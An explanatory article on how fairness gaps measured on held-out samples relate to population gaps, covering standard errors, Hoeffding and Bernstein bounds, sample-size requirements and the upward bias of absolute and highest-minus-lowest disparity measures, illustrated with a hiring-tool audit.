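# Do fairness gaps measured on held-out data match the gaps in the population? Sampling error in fair learning

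## Fairness gaps in a population and in a sample

In machine learning, a fairness gap is a difference between groups of people in how a classifier treats them. For example, loan software may approve a larger share of men than of women, and a hiring tool may miss good candidates more often in one ethnic group than in another. Companies, regulators and researchers usually measure these gaps on a few hundred or a few thousand records, but they want to draw conclusions about everyone the system will be used on. They can observe only the gap in the records, not the gap in the population. How well the two match depends on where the records came from and what people did with them before measuring the gap.

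### Classifiers, groups and samples

A classifier is a rule that uses the facts an organisation has about a case to predict one it doesn't have. Here the cases are people and the prediction is a yes or a no, such as whether an applicant would do a job well. Y is the true answer and Ŷ ("Y hat") is the prediction, with 1 for the favourable answer and 0 for the other. Some fields use 1 for the bad outcome, such as defaulting on a loan, which changes the meaning of the error rates below. This often causes confusion, according to the textbook chapter *Classification*.

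A group is a set of people who share a protected attribute, such as race, sex, religion or disability, or a combination of these. Removing the attribute from the classifier's inputs does not guarantee equal treatment, because other features often reveal it. *Classification* gives the example of visits to Pinterest, which correlated slightly with being female. A browsing history contains many such weak clues, which together can predict gender well. Auditors therefore compare results across groups. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, called such comparisons "oblivious" because they need only the true outcome, the prediction and the group.

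Statisticians treat the population as a probability distribution, like a fixed table with a row for every possible kind of person and a weight for how common that kind is. Sampling a person means picking a row at random in proportion to its weight, which does not change the table. Real populations change, partly in response to the decisions organisations make about them, so even the population gap describes the public as if it were fixed.

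A sample is a finite number of rows from that table. Developers usually divide the rows whose true outcomes they know into two parts. The learning algorithm adjusts the classifier until its predictions fit the first part, the training sample. Developers use the second part, the held-out sample or test set, only to evaluate the finished classifier. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) calls this split the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends.

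### Three rates and the gaps between them

Every rate has a denominator, and the rows that make up the denominator for one group are that rate's cell.

| Rate | Cell | Value in the population | Value in a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | All members of the group | Probability that Ŷ = 1 for a member | Members the classifier selects ÷ all members in the sample |
| True positive rate | Members with Y = 1 | Probability that Ŷ = 1 for a member with Y = 1 | Truly positive members it selects ÷ truly positive members in the sample |
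| False positive rate | Members with Y = 0 | Probability that Ŷ = 1 for a member with Y = 0 | Truly negative members it selects ÷ truly negative members in the sample |

The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups' selection rates, and the equal opportunity gap is the difference between their true positive rates. Equalized odds requires both the true positive rate and the false positive rate to be the same in every group. Each of these has a population version, which uses the third column of the table, and a sample version, which uses the last column. If the sample contains n members of a group and the classifier selects k of them, the sample selection rate is k/n, and the sample demographic parity gap between groups A and B is k_A/n_A − k_B/n_B. Many authors report only the absolute value of the difference.

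Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds and equal opportunity because they saw two flaws in demographic parity. A lender could satisfy demographic parity by accepting qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, so long as it accepted the same percentage of each group. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect predictor whenever the true outcome is more common in one group. Under equal opportunity, people who would pay back a loan have the same chance of getting one whichever group they belong to, but the criterion doesn't restrict how the lender treats those who would default.

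Equalized odds involves two gaps, one in true positive rates and one in false positive rates, and papers differ in how they combine them into one number. Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers*, average the two, weighting each by the share of people with the corresponding true outcome. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, take the larger. Suppose the true positive rates differ by 10 points, the false positive rates differ by 2, and 30% of people are truly positive. The weighted average is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 points and the larger gap is 10, so the classifier meets a 5-point tolerance only if the gaps are averaged.

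All these definitions are about probabilities, but the figures that people report are ratios of counts. Bastian and colleagues distinguish the two as the "true fairness risk" and the "empirical fairness risk". *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) defines the criteria as probabilities and then reports their empirical versions, on the grounds that these are easy to interpret and standard in the field. Hardt and colleagues openly set the difference aside. They reason that three yes-or-no variables have eight possible combinations, so the criteria depend on only eight numbers, which can be estimated very accurately from a sample "when A and Y are reasonably well balanced", where A is the protected attribute and Y is the outcome. That simplification is reasonable for two large groups with many people of each outcome, but not when one group is a small part of the data.

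### A screening tool and 2,100 applicants

Before adopting a tool that screens job applicants, an employer tests it on a held-out sample of 2,100 people. The tool selects 600 of the 2,000 people in group A and 24 of the 100 in group B. The selection rates are 30% and 24%, so the sample demographic parity gap is 6 percentage points. The ratio of the rates is 0.80, the threshold of the four-fifths rule in the US Code of Federal Regulations (2024).

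The measured gap depends slightly on the baseline. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) and *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) both compare each group with everyone. The tool selects 624 of 2,100 people, or 29.7%. Group B's rate is 5.7 percentage points below this overall rate, and group A's is only 0.3 points above it because A makes up 95% of the sample.

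The tool selected 24 applicants from group B. If it had selected 30, there would have been no gap. One more selection raises B's selection rate by a whole percentage point and A's by a twentieth of a point. The other two rates are calculated from even fewer people. If half of group B would do the job well, B's true positive rate is calculated from 50 people, so each one changes it by 2 points.

An employer with 10,000 applicants in group B, of whom the tool selected 2,400, would report the same 6-point gap and the same ratio, but with far stronger evidence. Fan and Wang (2026) point out in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* that identical observed gaps can correspond to substantially different underlying disparities. They describe some teams retraining models to remove what was mostly noise and others dismissing a disparity that was real and persistent. A fixed cut-off on the gap does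 not help because it treats small and large groups alike (*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, 2026).

### The step from the sample to the population

When the employer goes from "the gap among these 2,100 people is 6 points" to "the gap among all our applicants is about 6 points", the step needs five conditions:

1. Random rows: the rows are a random draw from the population of interest.
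2. Fixed classifier: the developers fixed the classifier before they saw these rows.
3. Enough rows: each cell has enough of them.
4. Unbiased measure: the measure of gap size adds no bias of its own.
5. Few comparisons: the auditor is comparing few groups and few models.

When all five hold, the sample gap estimates the population gap with a margin of error the employer can calculate. The argument can fail at any one of them, and the employer could not detect the failure from the 6-point figure alone.

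Fairness audit methods tend to assume that the data are a random sample. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, for example, assumes that the rows of a held-out dataset are drawn independently from a distribution P, so the audit's conclusions are about P. An employer who uses the audit cannot learn from it whether P describes the people who will apply next year.

Developers hold data out so that the classifier is fixed before they measure its fairness gap on those data. When the classifier is fixed, each new member of group B is an independent trial of its selection rate in that group. This no longer holds if the classifier has adapted to the rows. In the extreme case, a rule that memorises its training rows can show no gap on them and a gap of any size elsewhere. Zamani, Sadeghi and Skoglund (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and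 Fairness Constraints*, measure this dependence by the mutual information between the finished classifier and the group labels and features of the rows. The mutual information is zero when the developers finish the classifier before drawing the rows. It can grow each time they look at the data to adjust the model, choose among saved versions or decide when to stop. As it grows, the guarantee that the measured parity gap carries over to the population weakens.

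Held-out rows can also stop being strictly held out when someone uses them to set a classifier's threshold. Many classifiers compute a score and select everyone above a threshold, and *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) distinguishes the true gap at the true threshold from the empirical gap at an estimated one. If the employer uses the 2,100 applicants to set the threshold, those applicants have helped to build the classifier. Setting one threshold for one score compromises the test set only slightly, much less than a hundred rounds of tuning against it would.

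Because the classifier is fixed, the 6 points also describe this tool as it stands. Ehyaei and colleagues contrast two procedures. In the first, they train a model once and measure its gap on many fresh samples of 1,000 people. In the second, they train a new model on every sample. The second procedure includes the variation from training, which matters to an employer who plans to retrain the tool each year.

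The number of rows needed depends on the size of the smallest cell, and the employer's total of 2,100 is a poor guide to that. For an equal opportunity gap, Fan and Wang therefore record the number of truly positive people in the relevant subgroup. Combining attributes makes the problem worse because each further division leaves fewer people in every cell.

Even in an otherwise sound audit, the absolute gap can mislead. Suppose the tool selects both groups at exactly the same rate in the population. Over many samples, the signed gap would sometimes be above zero and sometimes below, and would average about zero. The absolute gap is never negative, so its average would be above zero, and an auditor who reports it will on average report a disparity where none exists.

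Making many comparisons also raises the chance of a misleading result. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, recalls a cartoon in which testing enough colours of jelly bean turns up one that is linked to acne at the usual level of statistical significance. An auditor who measures forty groups and reports the widest gap runs a similar risk, as does a developer who trains forty models and keeps the one with the narrowest gap.

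### Sampling error and systematic error

The difference between the employer's 6 points and the gap among all future applicants splits into two parts:

sample gap − gap of interest = (sample gap − gap in the source population) + (gap in the source population − gap of interest)

The source population is the population the rows came from, with its records as they are. The first bracket is sampling error, which depends on which rows are in the sample and shrinks as the cells grow. The second is systematic error, which stays the same however many rows of the same kind the employer collects. Suppose all 2,100 applicants came from one city, where the tool's true gap is 6 points, and the national gap is 2 points. A million more applicants from that city would bring the estimate closer to 6.

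Fan and Wang say that an observed gap can mislead because of sampling variability, subgroup imbalance and measurement error. Imbalance affects the first bracket by leaving one group with a small cell. Measurement error can enter the second. If supervisors' ratings decide who counts as having done the job well, and supervisors rate group B more harshly, the true positive rates will be wrong at any sample size. Ehyaei and colleagues allow for a nonzero second bracket by looking for the worst gap over every distribution within some distance of the observed data. This protects against shifts up to that distance, which someone has to choose.

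Failures of the random-rows condition affect the second bracket. The other four affect the first, so more rows weaken them, provided that the number of comparisons and the flexibility of the classifier do not grow as well. This includes the gap on the training sample, where chance error tends to make the gap look too small. Agarwal and colleagues, for example, search for the most accurate classifier among those whose parity gaps on the training rows are within a tolerance, which they widen slightly to allow for sampling error. Such a search favours classifiers that happen to have smaller gaps on these rows than in the population. A held-out sample plays no part in the search, so the 6-point gap measured there is as likely to be too small as too large.

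## How far a held-out gap strays by chance

The employer's 2,100 applicants are one of many samples it could have drawn. Suppose the tool's selection rates in the population are exactly 30% for group A and 24% for group B, a gap of 6 points, and the employer tests it repeatedly on fresh samples of the same size. On average, 24 of group B's 100 applicants would be selected, but 20 or 29 would not be unusual, and the sample gap would then be about 10 points or 1 point. For two groups and a classifier fixed in advance, a short calculation shows how much the gap varies between samples.

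### The standard error of a gap

Each member of group B is a trial that comes out as 1 (selected) with probability p_B and as 0 otherwise. The variance of one trial, meaning its average squared distance from the mean, is p_B(1 − p_B). Averaging n_B independent trials divides the variance by n_B, so group B's sample selection rate has variance p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B. The same reasoning applies to group A. Since the two groups contain different people, their errors are independent, and the variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances. Its square root is the standard error of the gap:

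SE = √( p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B )

The population rates are unknown, so auditors use the sample rates instead. When both cells are large, the sample gap is nearly normally distributed, and about 95% of samples give a gap within 1.96 standard errors of the population gap. *Uncertainty-Aware Fairness-Adaptive Classification Trees* (Gottard, Verrina and Giordano, 2024) gives the resulting Wald interval for a gap in selection rates, which is the sample gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. In most audits, the number of members sampled from each group is also random. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) proves that the normal approximation still holds in that case.

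For the employer, group A contributes 0.30 × 0.70 / 2,000 = 0.000105 to the variance and group B contributes 0.24 × 0.76 / 100 = 0.001824. The standard error is √0.001929, or 4.4 points, and the margin is 1.96 times that, or 8.6 points. The interval around the measured gap of 6 points therefore runs from 2.6 points in favour of group B to 14.6 points in favour of group A. If the population gap were 6 points, group B would be ahead in about 9 samples in 100.

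Group B accounts for 95% of the variance. If the employer tested a million members of group A instead of 2,000, the margin would fall only from 8.6 points to 8.4. With 1,000 members of group B instead of 100, the margin would fall to 3.3 points. For this reason, *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) measures the size of an audit by the number of people in its smallest group. The size of group A begins to matter only when B is the larger group. With 10,000 members of B and 2,000 of A, the margin is 2.2 points, and most of it comes from A.

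### Hoeffding's bound

The Wald interval can fail badly in small cells. Suppose the employer had only 20 members of group B and the tool selected none of them. The sample rate would be 0, so group B's term in the formula would be 0 × 1 / 20 = 0, and the interval would include no uncertainty about B's rate. Yet a tool that selects 10% of group B would select nobody out of 20 in about 12% of samples. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, encountered this problem when they audited a language model that selected only 0.094% of the records in an employment dataset. The estimated variance in a near-empty cell was close to zero, which made the significance tests there unstable. Ferrara and colleagues' procedure does not use the normal approximation when any of four counts (selected and rejected people, inside and outside the group) is below 30. The employer's actual audit would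 fall under that rule, because the tool selected 24 people from group B.

Wassily Hoeffding published an inequality in 1963 that avoids the approximation. If independent terms each lie within a known range, the probability that their sum exceeds its expected value by t or more is at most exp(−2t²/R), where R is the sum of the squared widths of those ranges.

A gap is such a sum. Each member of group A adds 1/n_A to it if the classifier selects them and 0 if not, and each member of group B subtracts 1/n_B or 0. The squared ranges add up to n_A × (1/n_A)² + n_B × (1/n_B)² = 1/n_A + 1/n_B. JanO, in *Hoeffding inequality for the difference of two sample means?*, a question on a physics forum, quotes Hoeffding's own corollary with this expression in it and asks how it follows from his result for a single mean. It follows by treating the difference as one sum over all the rows. Counting errors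 in both directions doubles the probability, so an auditor who accepts a total error probability of δ sets 2·exp(−2t²/(1/n_A + 1/n_B)) equal to δ and solves for t:

t = √( ln(2/δ) × (1/n_A + 1/n_B) / 2 )

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is 3.69. The employer's margin is therefore √(3.69 × 0.0105 / 2), or 13.9 points, compared with 8.6 points from the standard error.

The extra 5.3 points have two causes. Hoeffding's bound doesn't use the selection rates, so it has to hold even when both are one half, where a yes-or-no outcome varies most. Putting one half into the standard-error formula for both groups raises the margin from 8.6 to 10.0 points. The remaining 3.9 points arise because the normal curve only approximates the distribution of the gap, whereas Hoeffding's exponential is a guaranteed upper limit on the probability of a large error for every distribution within the range,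 and is not tight for any particular one.

In return, the bound holds at any sample size and for any rates. If group B has 20 members and none are selected, it still gives a margin of about 31 points. The other conditions for generalizing to the population still apply, and bounds are even wider for classifiers trained on the audited rows.

### Bernstein bounds

Hoeffding's bound is most wasteful when the rates are close to 0 or 1, because outcomes then vary much less than the worst case. Bernstein's inequality uses the variance. If v is the squared standard error of the gap and b is the most that one row can move it, the probability of an error larger than t is at most

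2·exp( −t² / (2v + 2bt/3) )

For small errors, the 2v term dominates, and the expression falls off like a normal curve with variance v. The other term allows for a few rows having an outsized effect.

In the employer's audit, b is 1/100, the weight of one member of group B, and Bernstein's inequality gives a margin of 13.2 points. This is only slightly smaller than Hoeffding's 13.9, because a selection rate of 24% is too close to one half for a large improvement. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, show that for large samples Bernstein's margin approaches Hoeffding's multiplied by twice the standard deviation of a single outcome. The multiplier is 0.85 at a rate of 24% and 0.34 at a rate of 3%. If a tool selects about 3% of each group, and the sample has 2,000 members of A and 1,000 of B, Hoeffding's margin is 5.3 points, Bernstein's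 is 1.9 and the standard-error margin is 1.3.

There is a catch, which is that v depends on the population rates. An auditor who puts the sample variance into Bernstein's inequality loses the guarantee. Maurer and Pontil's answer is an "empirical" Bernstein bound, which uses the sample variance and pays for it with a larger correction term. For a single rate measured on n people, the error in one direction is at most

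√( 2V·ln(2/δ)/n ) + 7·ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1))

with probability at least 1 − δ, where V is the sample variance. For group B's selection rate alone, with 100 people, a rate of 24% and 95% confidence in both directions together, Hoeffding's margin is 13.6 points. If the true variance were available, a variance-based bound would give 12.8. The empirical bound gives 23.0, and the correction term accounts for 10.3 of that. At a rate of 24% the empirical bound overtakes Hoeffding's only at about 12,000 people. At a rate of 3% it does so at about 150. So it is useful for rare outcomes and of little use for a small group with a middling selection rate.

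### Why gaps in error rates need more data

The calculations so far were for selection rates. If 20% of the applicants in each group would do the job well, the true positive rate is computed from only 400 people in group A and 20 in group B. Suppose the tool selects 70% of them in both groups. The standard error of the equal opportunity gap is then √(0.21/400 + 0.21/20) = 10.5 points, and the margin is about 21 points, compared with Hoeffding's margin of 31 points.

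Group B's false positive rate in the same audit is calculated from its other 80 members. If the tool wrongly selects 10% of them and 10% of their counterparts in group A, the margin of error on the false positive gap is about 7 points. An employer checking equalized odds would therefore measure that gap three times as precisely as the true positive gap.

*Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold* (Whittle, Ensor and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule for medical models, where the true positive rate is called sensitivity. To estimate a sensitivity s with a given standard error, a study needs s(1 − s)/(SE² × φ) participants, where φ is the share who truly have the condition. Dividing by φ converts the number of positive cases needed into the number of people to recruit. The paper suggests a 95% interval no wider than 10 points (plus or minus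 5). With a sensitivity of 0.7 and φ of 20%, that requires about 1,600 members of group B to estimate B's rate alone. Group B makes up 1 in 21 of the employer's applicants, so a random sample would need about 34,000 people to include that many.

Calculating true positive rates also requires outcome labels. The employer can calculate selection rates for anyone whose application it can run through the tool, including applicants it never hired, but true positive rates only for people whose job performance it knows.

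### How many people a given margin takes

Solving the standard-error formula for the sample size gives the number of people an auditor needs. With two groups of equal size and rates near one half, that number is 1.92/w² per group for a margin of error of w at 95% confidence. Hoeffding's bound gives 3.69/w². For a gap in true positive rates, these numbers apply only to truly positive people, so the auditor divides them by the share of such people in each group to get the group's total sample size.

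| Margin on the gap | People per group, normal approximation | People per group, Hoeffding | People per group for a true positive rate gap, 20% truly positive, normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 190 | 370 | 960 |
| ±5 points | 770 | 1,480 | 3,840 |
| ±3 points | 2,130 | 4,100 | 10,700 |
| ±2 points | 4,800 | 9,220 | 24,000 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many people. Published sample sizes are sometimes for estimating one rate, which takes half as many people as each group needs in a comparison. For instance, *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) uses Hoeffding's inequality to calculate that estimating a labelling error in one group to within 10 points takes 184 people. By the same method, estimating a gap between two groups to within 10 points takes 370 people in each.

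A given margin requires fewer people when the rates are away from one half. At the employer's rates, and with 2,000 members of group A, about 220 members of B would bring the margin down to 6 points, the size of the measured gap. But 220 is too few to detect a 6-point population gap reliably, because about half of all samples would show a smaller gap and their intervals would include zero. For an 80% chance of an interval that excludes zero, the employer needs about 520 members of B.

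The margin also depends on how the auditor divides the sample between the groups. If the employer tested 1,050 people from each group, the total would still be 2,100 but the margin would fall from 8.6 points to 3.8. This requires knowing people's groups before choosing whom to test, which is often impossible. Without that knowledge, halving group B's share of applicants doubles the total needed to keep the same margin. In Zamani and colleagues' bound for learned classifiers, the total grows with the inverse square of the smaller group's share, so halving that share quadruples the total.

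A sample of the recommended size can still include very few people from some groups. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* uses a dataset for predicting acute kidney injury in which 72% of patients are White, 8% Black and 2% Asian. The recommended minimum for building the model, from a standard calculation, is 511 patients. A random sample of that size contains about 370 White patients, 40 Black patients and 13 Asian patients. A rate near one half measured on 13 people has a margin of error of 27 percentage points.

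Medical researchers have applied the same arithmetic to claims that a model is fair. *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments* (Watson, Malik and colleagues, 2026) calculates how large a study must be to show that two groups' rates are close enough, meaning that the interval for their ratio lies wholly between 0.80 and 1.25. The study must have an 80% chance of showing this when the model performs equally well in both groups. In the paper's main setting, a quarter of the patients belong to the disadvantaged group and the model detects 75% of true cases. For sensitivity, the study needs about 600 patients when half of them have the condition, 1,200 when a quarter do, 3,100 when a tenth do and 30,700 when 1% do. Although the total varies fiftyfold, the disadvantaged group includes between 75 and 78 patients with the condition in all four cases.

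They also found that showing equal false negative rates takes about 11,100 patients, although the data are the same and the false negative rate is one minus the sensitivity. The number changes because the tolerance is set as a ratio, and a ratio of 0.80 allows a difference of 15 points at a rate of 75% but only 5 points at a rate of 25%. A tolerance one third as wide needs roughly nine times as many people, by the same inverse square as in the table.

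### Why no method escapes the inverse square

Without extra information, a more sophisticated statistic cannot greatly reduce the amount of data needed, as an example with two coins shows.

Suppose one of two coins is tossed n times, and we want to tell from the number of heads which coin it was. One lands heads 50% of the time and the other 55%, so their expected counts differ by 0.05n, while either count typically deviates from its expected value by about √n/2. After 100 tosses the expected counts are 50 and 55 and the typical deviation is 5, so the two coins produce much the same results. After 1,600 tosses the expected counts are 800 and 880 and the typical deviation is 20, so the coins are easy to tell apart. Because the expected difference grows with n and the typical deviation only with √n, coins half as far apart would take four times as many tosses to distinguish equally clearly.

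This argument is about counting heads, but *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), a textbook on learning by trial and error, contains a short proof that covers every possible decision rule. Suppose the rule has to be right at least 99% of the time whichever coin it faces. The probability that it answers "biased" must then be at least 0.99 with the biased coin and at most 0.01 with the fair one, a difference of at least 0.98. The proof sets a ceiling on that difference:

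1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For a single toss of two coins whose chances of heads are ½ and ½ + g, it is at most 8g².
2. For independent tosses the divergences add up, so n tosses give at most 8ng².
3. Pinsker's inequality limits how differently any event can behave under two distributions: twice the squared difference in its probability is at most the divergence. Here the difference is therefore at most 2g√n.

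The rule requires 2g√n to be at least 0.98, so n must be at least 0.24/g². That is about 100 tosses when g is 5 points and 2,400 when it is 1 point. A practical test needs more than this minimum, about 2,200 tosses for 99% reliability at 5 points. But the proof doesn't depend on which statistic the test uses, so with any statistic the required number of tosses grows at least in proportion to 1/g².

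The result also applies to fairness gaps. Suppose an auditor knows that group A's selection rate is 50% and that group B's is either 50% or 55%. A method that reliably estimated the gap to within 2 points would show which rate is correct, so it could also distinguish the coins. It therefore needs at least as many members of group B as the coin problem needs tosses.

Choosing whom to sample as the results come in does not help either. In *The Price of List Replicability* (2026), an algorithm may choose which of d coins to toss next based on the results so far. It still needs a number of tosses proportional to d/ε² to estimate every coin's rate to within ε, so with one coin per group, the total sample needed also grows with the number of groups.

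The lower limit is smaller when outcomes are rare. A lemma in *Distribution Testing in the Presence of Arbitrarily Dominant Noise with Verification Queries* (2025) shows that telling apart two coins with rates a and b takes a number of tosses proportional to the smallest of a, b, 1 − a and 1 − b, divided by (b − a)². The limit for rates of 1% and 2% is therefore about fifty times lower than for rates of 50% and 51%, although both pairs differ by one percentage point. Bernstein bounds use the same fact.

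Unlabelled data can make the estimate of a gap more accurate. In *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?*, Ji, Smyth and Steyvers (2020) consider an auditor who knows the outcomes of only a few people and has many others without known outcomes. The auditor uses the labelled people to fit a curve for each group that converts the classifier's score into the probability of a positive outcome. The groups' curves are pulled towards each other, so that a small group's curve also draws on a large group's data. The auditor then applies the curves to the unlabelled people and counts their expected outcomes along with the known ones. In Ji and colleagues' experiments, this gave markedly more accurate estimates than the labelled data alone. The gain depends on the fitted curves having roughly the right shape. Ji and colleagues prove that the average error in the estimated gap is at most the sum of the two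 curves' errors, and more unlabelled data does not correct a wrong curve.

### Have test sets become large enough?

Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, made an early estimate of how large a bias test set should be. The test case was software that works out which noun a pronoun refers to, which may be more accurate on sentences that fit gender stereotypes, such as those where "he" refers to a doctor. Ethayarajh used Bernstein's inequality to calculate that an auditor needs 11,903 sentences, half of them stereotypical, before the 95% confidence interval around a measured accuracy gap of 5 points excludes zero. WinoBias, the largest such dataset at the time, had 3,160 sentences, enough to support a claim of bias only for gaps of 9.75 points or more.

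The paper was right that researchers were reporting gaps without any margin of error, but its estimates of the required sample size are too high. In its calculation, a sentence contributes 0 to the estimate if the system gets it right, and +2 or −2 if the system gets it wrong, depending on which half the sentence belongs to. The variance is about four times the error rate. Ethayarajh assumed the largest possible variance, 4, which would mean that the system fails on practically every sentence. With an error rate of 20%, the same formula gives about 2,450 sentences, which is fewer than WinoBias contains. Hoeffding's bound for two halves of fixed size gives about 2,950 without any assumption about the error rate. By the standard-error formula, WinoBias has a margin of 2.8 points at a 20% error rate, so it is large enough to detect a gap of 5 points but not a gap of 1 or 2.

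Ethayarajh's own check of the intervals also suggests that they were wider than necessary. The check used MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for testing language understanding, with its ten genres as the groups and disagreement among human annotators as the error. With samples of only 100 examples, the 95% intervals contained the true difference every time, when they should have missed it about once in twenty.

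Ji and colleagues raised a similar concern the same year, under milder assumptions. They considered a population in which the smaller group makes up 20%, 20% of each group is truly positive, and the true positive rates are 95% and 90%. To have a 95% chance of estimating the 5-point gap to within 1 point, an auditor needs at least 96,000 labelled people. The standard-error formula gives about 98,000 if the smaller group has the lower rate, so the large sample size is not the result of a loose bound. In either case, fewer than 4,000 of those people are truly positive members of the smaller group.

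The test sets that Ji and colleagues collected from the fairness literature were far smaller. The largest had 13,730 people, the two from the COMPAS criminal-risk data had 2,056 and 1,337, German Credit had 334, and a set of firefighter promotion exams had 40. In German Credit, 21% of people are in the less favoured age group and 17% of all people are positive. If both age groups have the same share of positives, the true positive rate for the less favoured group is estimated from about 12 people. Ji and colleagues also drew samples of 50, 100 and 200 people from four datasets, a thousand times each. Many of the estimated gaps were two or three times the true gap, and a sizeable share had the wrong sign.

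Test sets have since grown a great deal, but their smallest cells have grown much less. Zhang and Chu's 2026 audits covered four public tasks with 19,938 to 75,763 test rows each. In the smallest task, which predicts whether patients with diabetes will return to hospital within 30 days, some comparisons of true positive rates by race are between a group with 43 readmissions and one with 31. If a model flags about a quarter of each, the margin of error on the gap is 20 points. Zhang and Chu counted a gap of more than 5 points as a failure. For 17 of 60 such verdicts, the 95% interval included 5 points, so another sample of the same size could easily have reversed the result.

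The same pattern appears in medical studies. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* had data on 45,602 women, but 25 of its 29 subgroups contained fewer than 300 positive cases. A sensitivity near 70% measured on 300 cases has a margin of error of 5 points. Among women whose records did not specify their ethnicity, a subgroup with 83 cases, sensitivity was 6 points lower with AI than with human readers, with an interval from 12.7 points lower to 0.6 points higher. Watson and colleagues describe a model that detects a gene mutation in lung cancers from microscope slides, tested on 1,465 patients. About 6% of them had Asian ancestry and a quarter had the mutation, so around 22 had both. With so few cases, the test had almost no chance of showing equal sensitivity, though it had plenty of patients to show equal specificity, the share of people without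 the mutation whom the model clears.

Row counts can also overstate how much information a cell holds. The formulas treat every row as an independent trial, but in Zhang and Chu's hospital data, 3,266 of the 13,998 test patients appear more than once. The 43 readmissions came from 38 patients, and the 31 came from 24. Two stays by the same patient tend to have similar scores and outcomes, so the true margin on that gap is probably wider than 20 points.

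## Why small samples exaggerate the size of a gap

Chance errors in a signed gap cancel out over many samples. Group A's sample selection rate averages p_A and group B's averages p_B, so the difference averages p_A − p_B, however small the sample. But most measures of gap size drop the sign. They use the absolute difference between two groups, the difference between the highest and lowest rates among several groups, or the spread of all the groups' rates. Errors in these measures do not cancel, so the measures are too large on average, especially when the groups' samples are small.

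### The absolute gap between two groups

Suppose the employer's tool selects exactly 30% of both groups in the population. With 2,000 members of A and 100 of B, the standard error of the gap is 4.7 points. The signed gap averages zero across samples, but the absolute gap averages 3.7 points, because the average absolute value of a normal distribution centred on zero is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the standard error. About one sample in five would show an absolute gap at least as large as the 6 points the employer measured.

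The general result is Jensen's inequality. For a convex function, one whose graph curves upward or has an upward kink, the average of the function is at least the function of the average. The absolute value is convex, so

E|sample gap| ≥ |E(sample gap)| = |population gap|

The average absolute gap across samples equals the size of the true gap only if the sample gap never changes sign. If the true gap is several standard errors wide, sign changes are rare and the bias is negligible. If the true rates are 30% and 28%, the absolute sample gap averages 4.0 points, twice the true value. If they are 30% and 24%, it averages 6.3 points, only slightly above the true 6.

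The bias shrinks as the smaller cell grows. When both groups have a true rate of 30% and A has 2,000 members, the measured absolute gap averages 8.2 points with 20 members of B, 1.8 points with 500 and 0.9 points with 10,000. In the earlier example, 20 members of B would do the job well and the tool finds 70% of such people in both groups, so the measured equal opportunity gap would average 8.4 points.

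Reporting a signed gap does not help if the auditor chooses which group's rate to subtract after seeing the data. An auditor who calls the group with the higher sample rate "favoured" and reports its lead over the other group is reporting the absolute gap.

### The gap between the highest and lowest groups

With more than two groups, auditors often subtract the lowest rate from the highest. The lowest is then probably a group that was unlucky in the sample and the highest one that was lucky. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) gives the average size of this effect for groups that are truly equal. The lowest of two groups is on average 0.56 standard errors below the true rate, the lowest of three 0.85, of four 1.03 and of five 1.16. By symmetry the highest is as far above it, so doubling these numbers gives the average gap. For a true selection rate of 30% in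 every group, the results are:

| People in each group | 2 groups | 3 groups | 5 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 2.5 points | 3.4 points |
| 400 | 2.6 points | 3.9 points | 5.3 points |
| 100 | 5.2 points | 7.8 points | 10.7 points |

None of these gaps exists in the population. When groups differ in size, the smallest usually have the highest and lowest measured rates. A group with one member has a measured rate of 0% or 100%, so that rate will nearly always be the highest or lowest.

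### Six summary measures

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined the measures that researchers and open-source tools use to summarise differences among many groups. They tested six:

- the highest group rate minus the lowest
- the highest divided by the lowest
- the largest distance of any group from the average
- the average distance from the average
- the variance of the group rates
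- the generalized entropy index, which economists use to measure income inequality

They had not found anyone using the variance for this purpose, but included it because its bias has an exact formula.

Lum and colleagues simulated 5,000 people divided equally among K groups, with K ranging from 5 to 150. The groups' true performance was evenly spaced between a lower limit and 90%. They varied the lower limit and included a case where it was also 90%, which made all groups equal. They then drew each group's results at random, computed all six disparity measures and averaged them over 1,000 repetitions. Every measure overestimated the true disparity, and the error grew with the number of groups because each group became smaller. When the groups were truly equal, the binomial distribution they used implies a measured gap between the best and worst groups of about 2 percentage points with 5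 groups of 1,000 people, and about 26 points with 150 groups of 33.

Small samples also make comparisons between attributes unreliable. Suppose a model's true accuracy varies as much across 15 age groups as across 40 languages, and the same number of people is divided evenly among the groups in each case. All six measures would on average show more disparity by language, because each language has fewer people. A company that trusted them might retrain the model to reduce the language disparity, and lose some accuracy, even though the two disparities were actually equal.

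### Subtracting the sampling variance

Write Y_k for the sample rate of group k, μ_k for its true rate and σ_k² for the variance of Y_k from sample to sample. The variance of the group rates is the sum of the squared distances of Y_k from their average, divided by K − 1. On average, Y_k² exceeds μ_k² by σ_k². Working this through the formula gives

average measured variance = true variance between groups + average of the σ_k²

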